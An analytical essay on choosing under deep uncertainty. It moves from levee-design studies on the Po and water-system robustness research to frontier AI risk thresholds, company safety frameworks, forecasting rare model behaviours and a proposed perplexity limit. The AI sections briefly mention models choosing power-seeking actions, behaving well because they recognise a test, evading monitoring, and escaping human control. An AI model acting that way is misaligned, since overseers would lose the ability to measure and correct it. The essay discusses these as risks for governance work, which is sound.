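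In two other areas, Oglio–Mincio C and Secchia–Panaro A, the best option depends on how strong the levees are. Raising them is worth the money only if they are weak, so a soil survey could settle the choice. In Crostolo–Secchia B, none of the 15 beliefs changed the ranking, and strengthening looks like a sound choice there.

Raising the levees stays in first place in Crostolo–Secchia C, but second place switches between strengthening them and doing nothing, as it also does in Oglio–Mincio B. Ciullo and colleagues write that doing nothing is better than strengthening when levees are weak, and call this logical because works are most effective on weak levees. That reason would suggest that doing nothing is worse when levees are weak, so the direction of the change is unclear.

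### Limits of the Po study

Ciullo and colleagues meant mainly to demonstrate a method. They counted only damage to homes, chose the 15 curves for simplicity, and say that a real study should get its curves from experts. All 15 curves have the same standard deviation, so the test covers different beliefs about the average strength of levees but not about how much their strength varies.

The ranking treats each area separately, although the same works affect all of them. Strengthening the levees greatly reduces total damage, but it keeps more water in the river, which increases damage in some areas downstream. It can even flood an area that stayed dry in every run with the existing levees. Ciullo and colleagues accept that a full design would require repeating the analysis until it found measures satisfactory for the whole system. Someone would still have to decide how much extra damage one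 area should bear to protect another.

The uniform assumption also affects the damage limit, because the limit depends on the worst quarter of runs, which in turn depends on how often the sampled levees break at low water. Reweighting changes how often each option stays within the limit, but the limit is still based on uniform sampling.

Sampling the 52 stretches independently makes it almost certain that at least one will be weak. Each has a 10% chance of a breach level at least 1.8 m below its crest, so the chance that at least one of them is that weak is 1 − 0.9^52, or 99.6%. It would be 11% if every stretch followed the middle curve and 0.2% if every stretch followed the strongest. A modeller who samples this way to favour no outcome is still assuming that a river 1.8 m below the top of its levees would almost always break through somewhere. Because upstream breaches take water out of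 the river, this assumption may also have made the downstream areas look safer than they are.

Reweighting takes little computing time but loses precision. A weighted sample of n runs is about as precise as n/w ordinary runs, where w is the average squared weight. For one stretch and one of these curves, w is about 1.88, so 4,500 weighted runs are equivalent to about 2,400 ordinary ones. The averages multiply across independent stretches, so reweighting all seven improved stretches leaves the equivalent of about 54 runs, far too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.76 from 0.74. Reweighting all 52 stretches leaves the equivalent of less than one run. The method therefore works well when one or two uncertain inputs matter but poorly when there are dozens.

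### Evidence from other water systems

Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, studied the Upper Colorado River, where hundreds of holders of water rights compete for a limited supply. They built their scenarios in four ways:

- uniform samples around recent conditions
- scenarios based on climate projections
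- scenarios based on reconstructions of the distant past
- uniform samples over a range wide enough to include the other three.

The choice changed which factors mattered most and which users looked most robust. According to a summary in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, both the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could differ starkly. The difference in factors is a practical problem because agencies use these analyses to decide what to measure. An agency that relies on the wrong factor may spend years monitoring something that gives little warning of a shortage.

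An earlier conference abstract from the project, *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty* (2019), concluded that designing the scenarios is itself deeply uncertain. Quinn and colleagues recommend working with several competing hypotheses, because nobody can tell which scenarios are most plausible.

Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, ran the same RDM study of Ethiopian reservoirs with four kinds of input distribution: uniform, normal, and wider versions of both. They judged the reservoirs by net present value and by the share of farmers' water demand they met. Wider ranges gave lower robustness scores, so a score means little unless the reader knows the range used. The choice of distribution also affected which weaknesses scenario discovery found in the most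 robust design.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020). The study used the Lake Problem, a standard test case in which a town chooses how much pollution to release into a lake each year for a century. Too much can push the lake past a tipping point. The model has five uncertain inputs, including the rate at which the lake removes pollution naturally.

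McPhail and colleagues tested 4,611 pollution plans on 300 sets of scenarios. Some sets covered the ranges evenly, some clustered around four different futures, and others ran from the best conditions to the worst. Changing the kind of set usually changed the robustness scores by more than 10%, but the plans mostly ranked in the same order. If this held generally, a planner could rely on the ranking rather than the scores.

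One reason for caution is that all the sets used the same limits for the five inputs, so the test changed how scenarios filled each range but not how wide the range was. Width can affect which plan does better. McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand, and a plan that adapts did better over a wide one.

The other reason is that they compared rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of plans keep the same order. With 4,611 plans there are 10.6 million pairs, so even a correlation of 0.9 means, if there are no ties, that about 530,000 pairs have switched order, and the best plan could be in some of them. On the Po there were only three options, and one swap at the top was enough to change the decision. McPhail and colleagues say that their specific results probably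 apply only to their case.

The effect can be larger when a computer designs the options as well as ranking them, because the scenarios then affect the designs too. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* describes such a test in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, where the designs differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios the computer used. This matters most to planners who trust some of those scenarios more than others.

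### Robust by which measure?

Even with fixed scenarios, analysts have to turn thousands of results into one score. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, divide this into three choices. Analysts first choose what to measure in each scenario, which can be the result, the regret compared with the best option, or only whether the result is acceptable. They then choose which scenarios to include, such as all of them or only the worst. Finally, they choose how to combine the values, such as by taking an average or a measure of spread.

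In the invented levee example, the better option depends on how robustness is measured, even though the levees stay the same. Strengthening has the higher average success rate if every band of breach levels counts equally. It also has the smaller maximum regret, 10 percentage points against 25 for raising. But raising has the better worst case, a success rate of 70% against 65%. A planner who wants a success rate of at least 70% in as many bands as possible would choose raising, which reaches it in all four, while strengthening reaches it in three. If the requirement is 80%, the planner would choose strengthening, which reaches it in two bands, while raising reaches it in one.

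The earlier studies that McPhail and colleagues review also differ on how much the choice of method matters. One found that three approaches to choosing under uncertainty gave similar results. Another compared two regret measures with two measures based on acceptable results. It found that the choice of measure could significantly affect which option ranked first, although the two regret measures tended to agree. A high robustness score is therefore of little use to a decision-maker who doesn't know which measure produced it.

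*Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of six robustness measures, narrow and wide sets of scenarios, and two ways of designing options, using Lake Como in Italy and a hypothetical dam in northern Australia. One way of designing options finds the best ones for each scenario and then checks which are robust, while the other searches for robust options directly. The choice between them could make a significant difference when the scenarios covered a wide range, but how much depended on the robustness measure. Changing one of these choices at a time can therefore miss part of the effect, as it did with van Dantzig's constants.

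Hadjimichael (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems*, reports a similar result for the Upper Colorado. Hadjimichael concludes from hundreds of thousands of simulated scenarios that no single measure captures how the whole system responds. The main cause of shortages differs between users, and for a single user it can also differ between mild and severe shortages. An analyst who studies mild shortages may therefore learn little about the rare, severe ones.

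### In defence of uniform sampling

Supporters of RDM have a good reason to sample widely and evenly, because they are looking for failures. Suppose the middle fragility curve is right and the levees fail badly only when the breach level is more than 1.85 m below the crest. Of 4,500 runs drawn from that curve, about six would fall in this region. Uniform sampling would put about 340 there, enough to show what goes wrong. Reis and Shortridge, who found that distributions affect the results, still recommend uniform sampling over an extended range.

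Adding probabilities afterwards is also much easier than recovering scenarios that nobody ran. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early RDM study of climate policy by David Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax alone with a tax combined with subsidies for new technology. Robalino and Lempert first simulated the policies without assigning probabilities, then mapped which policy was better for each combination of two probabilities. One was the probability of high climate damage, and the other was the probability of an economy in which new technology becomes cheaper or better understood as more people adopt it. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. A minister could use that map without first agreeing with anyone on the probabilities.

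Lempert and colleagues also wrote in 2006 that RDM "does not determine the best strategy". In their view, it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs, and people then decide. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still presents RDM as a way to examine many scenarios and objectives together.

These replies convincingly defend uniform sampling as a way to search, but they don't justify ranking options by the share of uniformly sampled scenarios in which they succeed. Strengthening's 0.81 in Oglio–Mincio B is such a share. Readers can reasonably ask whether anyone believes that all breach levels are equally likely, as this ranking assumes.

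### Stating the beliefs openly

Some critics would prefer analysts to state probabilities. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke deep uncertainty to prevent anyone from quantifying it. Cooke traces the idea to the economist Frank Knight, and thinks Knight meant subjective probability and expected scientists to measure it.

Doss-Gollin and Keller (2023), in *A Subjective Bayesian Framework for Synthesizing Deep Uncertainties in Climate Risk Management*, propose a compromise in which they first run a wide range of scenarios, as in RDM, and then weight them by several explicit beliefs. Their example is a $200,000 house in Norfolk, Virginia, whose owner can raise it by up to 12 feet (3.7 m) to avoid floods. The scenarios come from four models of sea-level rise, each run with four paths of greenhouse gas emissions.

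The scenarios are pooled from 16 sets of simulations, so there is no simple sampling density h to divide by. Doss-Gollin and Keller instead order the scenarios by sea-level rise by 2100 and give each one the probability of the interval that extends halfway to its neighbours on either side. If three neighbouring scenarios have rises of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 m, the middle one gets the probability that the rise is between 0.45 and 0.65 m. A cluster of similar scenarios shares the weight of a small interval, so a model doesn't gain influence just because someone ran it more often.

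They compared three beliefs. Raising the house by 6 feet (1.8 m) costs 73% of its value.

| Belief about sea-level rise, 2022–2100 | Median rise | Flood damage avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.22 m | About $0.70 |
| Uncertain | 0.55 m | Nearly $1.00 |
| Rapid | 1.21 m | About $1.25 |

Raising the house is worthwhile under the rapid belief but wastes money under the slow one. If the owner considers only these two beliefs, raising it is worthwhile when the rapid one is more than about 55% likely. Raising it only slightly is a bad choice under all three beliefs, because any lift has a high fixed cost.

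The weights also show which scientific assumptions each belief implies. Under the rapid belief, most of the weight falls on a model in which Antarctic ice can disappear quickly, and especially on its runs with the highest emissions. Some researchers consider that emissions path unlikely under current policies. A homeowner who learns this may want to revise the belief. Weighting all 16 combinations equally would have hidden the issue.

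The method still works only if someone can state a sensible distribution. Doss-Gollin and Keller chose their three distributions for illustration, and they admit that one expert would have to weigh everything from emissions to ice-sheet behaviour. A bank supervisor who optimises against the worst distribution in a set doesn't have to choose a single distribution, but must still choose the set.

### A practical test of a robust choice

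These studies suggest a test for any option described as robust. The invented levee example is simple enough to show each step.

1. **Reweight the existing runs.** Use several distributions that informed people actually hold, and check how many ordinary runs the weighted sample is worth. In the example, the middle curve is enough to move raising from second place to first.
2. **Widen the range, and also narrow it.** Widening requires new runs, because no weight can bring back a value that the analyst never sampled. Narrowing doesn't. If breaches more than 1.5 m below the crest are impossible, strengthening and raising tie at 76.7%, so strengthening's lead under uniform sampling depends entirely on the weakest levees.
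3. **Correlate the inputs.** Neighbouring levees often have similar soil, so one weak stretch makes another more likely. If two stretches are independent, both are among the weakest tenth in 1% of scenarios. With a correlation of 0.8 between them in a normal model, the figure is nearly 6%. Hadjimichael is extending the Colorado work in this direction with *copulas*, functions that join separate distributions with a chosen dependence.
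4. **Report which belief changes the choice.** With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, raising is the better option if the average breach level is between roughly 0.63 and 1.33 m below the crest, and strengthening is better outside that range. Engineers can compare those figures with soil samples and records of past breaches.

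## Frontier AI: thresholds without an agreed way to estimate the risk

The Po study treated the strength of the levees as unknown, but it had a working model of the river and of flood damage to houses. Nobody has a comparable model of how *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems, might cause a disaster. Specialists worry most about biological weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that lacks a stable scientific consensus and has made limited use of established risk management methods.

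At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable, even though there is no agreed way to estimate those risks. They left open whether to state the thresholds as levels of risk or in terms of something easier to measure.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two main kinds of threshold. With a risk threshold, a company might refuse to release a model that adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack killing over 1,000 people. A capability threshold is defined by what the model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A model that crosses it needs extra safeguards before the company may go ahead.

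A model's capability is only a proxy for its risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. The computing power used in training is an even weaker proxy. The EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk.

Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the risk threshold first, then tracing the pathways from a model's capabilities to harm and finding the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. The company can then test for that capability, which is much easier than estimating the risk each time. They give several reasons for starting with risk:

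- Deaths or dollars provide a common unit. Without one, a company might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons and never notice.
- A limit set in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the analysts found is acceptable.
- Companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and not how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict as well as too lax.

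They don't want a risk threshold to decide anything by itself yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. This seems right, but converting a risk estimate into a capability threshold doesn't remove the error in the estimate. Suppose analysts think a model reaches the risk limit when it solves 60% of the tasks in some test, and that every ten-point increase in this score triples the risk. If their risk estimate is ten times too low, the threshold should have been about 39%. However carefully the company measures capability, it will compare the result with a threshold that is about 21 percentage points too high.

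### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Terrorists and criminals can do harm without AI, so Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting a model's *marginal risk*, the increase in risk it causes over some baseline. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They say it is unclear which baseline to use.

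Whether a new model meets a company's risk limit can depend on the baseline used to measure the increase. Suppose that without any AI the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths is 10 in 10,000. Models already in use have raised it to 14, and a new model would raise it to 16. If the company's limit is an increase of 3 in 10,000, the new model meets it when compared with existing models, an increase of 2, but exceeds it when compared with no AI, an increase of 6.

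| Baseline | Before | After | Increase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 16 | 6 | Fails |
| AI already in use | 14 | 16 | 2 | Passes |
| AI in use plus an equally capable rival model expected soon | 16 | 16 | 0 | Passes |

The second baseline lets risk build up. If five successive releases each add 2 in 10,000, each passes, and the total rises from 14 to 24 in 10,000. The third baseline lets each company behave recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to. The first would block a model that adds almost nothing while equally dangerous ones stay on the market. A company or regulator could combine two limits, one on each release and one on the total increase since a fixed date. A cap of 10 in 10,000 above the level without AI would stop the fourth of those five releases.

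### What companies and regulators have written down

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published scores for the safety frameworks of 12 companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) based the scores on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. Meta scored highest, with 22%, on defining how much risk the company will accept.

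None of the 12 companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave only the severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither definition shows whether the company would accept a 1% chance of such an event or only a one-in-a-million chance. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned AI because it regarded its thresholds for that risk as exploratory. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

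The scores cover companies' public promises, which may differ from what they do. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But anyone can check the finding about probabilities by reading the documents. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have neglected to borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas adequate methods for analysing the risk may not exist yet.

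Regulators have not set a number for acceptable risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Companies that follow it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may add estimates of risk. They must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, but each company decides what "acceptable" means. California's SB-53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, which gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague.

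Some companies have since dropped commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, which no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally if it can't make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the change.

### Borrowing limits from aviation and nuclear power

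A regulator could set a numerical risk limit by copying an existing one. Most regulators have done so, according to Koessler and colleagues, which may be why so many industries limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. A copied limit is useful because a society has already lived with it, and because it comes from outside the company, which therefore can't choose it to suit a model it has already built.

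Regulators agree less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for Swiss installations and tunnels. If an AI developer could choose which industry's limit to copy, its options would differ by a factor of up to 100,000. It would also need to say what the limit covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Similarly, if AI companies could release any model with a risk of catastrophe up to 1 in 10,000, ten companies that each released four models a year could create a total risk of about 0.4% a year.

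The main difficulty is showing that a model meets the limit. By the 3/p rule used for airliners, confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 per model-year takes 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with 50 frontier models in use. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is much stricter, but it is backed by decades of accident investigations and tests of individual parts. Nuclear analysts have few accidents to count, but they can measure how often a diesel generator fails to start.

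AI also has adversarial users, who will keep rephrasing a question to get a dangerous answer. Suppose a safeguard fails on one random prompt in a million. A person who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of getting through. Once someone posts a working prompt online, everybody else's chance is close to 100% until the developer fixes it. Unlike a pump's failure rate, which is nearly fixed, the failure rate in testing is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

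Finally, AI systems change too fast to build up a safety record. The calculations for self-driving cars showed that evidence from an old version is of little use unless the assessor is very sure the new one is no worse. A new AI model is normally more capable than the last, and its greater capability might make it more dangerous.

I would not conclude from this that borrowed numbers are useless.

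A regulator can learn from aviation and nuclear power how much risk the public has tolerated from other technologies. Showing that a particular AI model stays below that level requires separate evidence, and there are two main proposals for producing it.

### Extrapolating from rare answers

A developer can test a model on thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value statistics, which also underlie the estimates for Dutch dikes, to predict a model's behaviour at that scale from a small test.

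A language model's answers are partly random, so a query that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a dangerous reply. Jones and colleagues measure each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and assume that the tail of the scores is exponential:

P(score above ψ) = e^(b − aψ).

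The highest score among n queries lies roughly where this probability equals 1/n. Solving for ψ and converting back gives

−ln p_max = C × n^(−1/a), where C = e^(−b/a).

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so that −ln p is 9.21, and the fitted value of 1/a is 0.2. For a million queries, −ln p_max is 9.21 × 1,000^(−0.2) = 2.31, so the worst query would elicit the behaviour with a probability p_max of about 10%, even though the behaviour looked negligible in the test.

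Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing power-seeking actions, extrapolating to as many as 1,000 times more queries than they had used for the fit. In their experiments on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding which problems to fix before release. They are less suited to checking whether the risk is below a fixed limit, because a tenfold error can easily change the answer and about one forecast in seven was off by more.

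Some error is unavoidable because the fit depends on the few highest scores. With ten scores, the standard error of 1/a is roughly a third of its value. In the example, moving 1/a by one standard error either way changes the forecast from 10% to 3% or 22%.

A developer can run another million queries to check the forecast, which is a great advantage over using the method for floods. But the method works only if users' queries resemble the test queries, and people searching for a way past the safeguards will send different ones. It would also fail if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, much as an extrapolation from tide gauges would fail if there were storms of a kind not in the record. And the forecast covers only dangerous answers, which are one step on the way to a disaster.

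### Multiplying expert estimates

In the other approach, analysts divide the whole pathway into steps, ask experts for the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply these probabilities. In an invented example, the limit on a model's added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Step | Middle estimate | Experts' range |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model for a biological attack | 5% | 1.7–15% |
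| It gets past the safeguards | 10% | 3.3–30% |
| The model's help makes the difference between failing and producing a working weapon | 5% | 1.7–15% |
| The attack kills more than 1,000 people | 10% | 3.3–30% |

The product of the middle estimates is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 40,000, which is well below the limit. Raising any one estimate to the top of its range triples the result to 1 in 13,000, and the model still passes. Changing only one estimate at a time would therefore make the verdict look robust.

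Varying all four steps together gives a different picture. With every step at the top of its range, the risk is 1 in 490, and with every step at the bottom it is 1 in 3.2 million. To weigh the cases in between, suppose that each range covers 90% of a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 3, which gives the logarithm of each step a variance of 0.446, as in the nuclear example. If the errors in any two steps have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the logarithm of the product is

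σ² = 4 × 0.446 + 12 × 0.446 × ρ,

and the mean risk is the median times e^(σ²/2).

| Correlation between errors | Median risk | Mean risk | Chance that the true risk exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 16,400 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 7,300 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 26% |

On mean risk, the model passes if the errors are independent and fails if their correlation is above about 0.18, even though the experts' ranges are the same in every row. There are good reasons to expect a correlation above 0.18. If the model is more capable than its tests indicate, it will probably help at several steps, and experts who share a mistaken view of terrorists' skills will be wrong about more than one step in the same direction.

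Koessler and colleagues sensibly suggest asking different assessors about different steps, so that no one can steer the total towards a desired answer. But an assessor who sees only one step has no reason to think about how errors in the steps are related. Someone else has to supply the correlation, and it is simplest to leave it out.

Experts have already estimated the risk for a whole pathway. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of them did not expect that capability before 2030, but a test found that a model already had it in 2025. A company that relied on their timing would have used 0.3% when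 the 1.5% estimate applied.

Outsiders can't run a sensitivity analysis like the one above on the companies' own models of harm. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies had published probabilities or severities for those models.

A developer that wants to release a model has many ways to get a favourable answer, as banks did when they calculated their own capital requirements. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the mean risk is more than twice the limit. If the developer lowers each of the four estimates by a quarter, they all stay well inside the experts' ranges, but the result is multiplied by 0.75⁴ = 0.32 and the model passes at 1 in 13,600. The model also passes if the developer reports the median instead of the mean, or assumes independence. The developer can also leave out other pathways. Five pathways that each carry a risk of 1 in 16,400 all pass individually,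 but their combined risk is 1 in 3,300, which is over the limit.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors or make their own. A regulator would at least need to fix the baseline, the list of pathways, the treatment of correlation and the choice between mean and median before seeing any results.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

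In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that avoids estimating harm altogether. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. If the model gives probability qᵢ to the i-th piece of text that actually comes next, its loss over n pieces is

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ, and its *perplexity* is e^loss.

Both fall as the predictions improve. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that OpenAI's score was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had since dropped below 0.8.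 (Perplexity itself can't be below 1, so these figures are its logarithm.)

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

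Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply included Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for solving problems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's figures gave GPT-4.5 a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but also a lower overall capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart.

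The second drawback is that companies could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler version, in which a model gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a symbol that makes up one-thousandth of the test text, would raise the loss by about 0.23, more than OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.99 to just under 0.8. Auditors would probably notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect harder cases, such as a company that changes its training objective for reasons that may or may not be genuine.

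Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress. It estimates that models with published weights and the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly once a limit gives companies a reason to focus entirely on other kinds of training.

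Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think slowing down is urgent and companies could amend the standard later. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could jump if someone stole the methods or the limit was relaxed. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to monitoring and to how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

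These additions would catch models like o3, but none of the measures is a probability of harm. Loss is a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk, so a company would still need a model of the pathways to harm to know how much risk it was accepting at a given loss. OpenAI's suggestion for the first limit is more promising because, like aviation's ban on single failures, it doesn't require anyone to estimate the tail. The limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but someone other than the developer would have to test whether the monitoring works.
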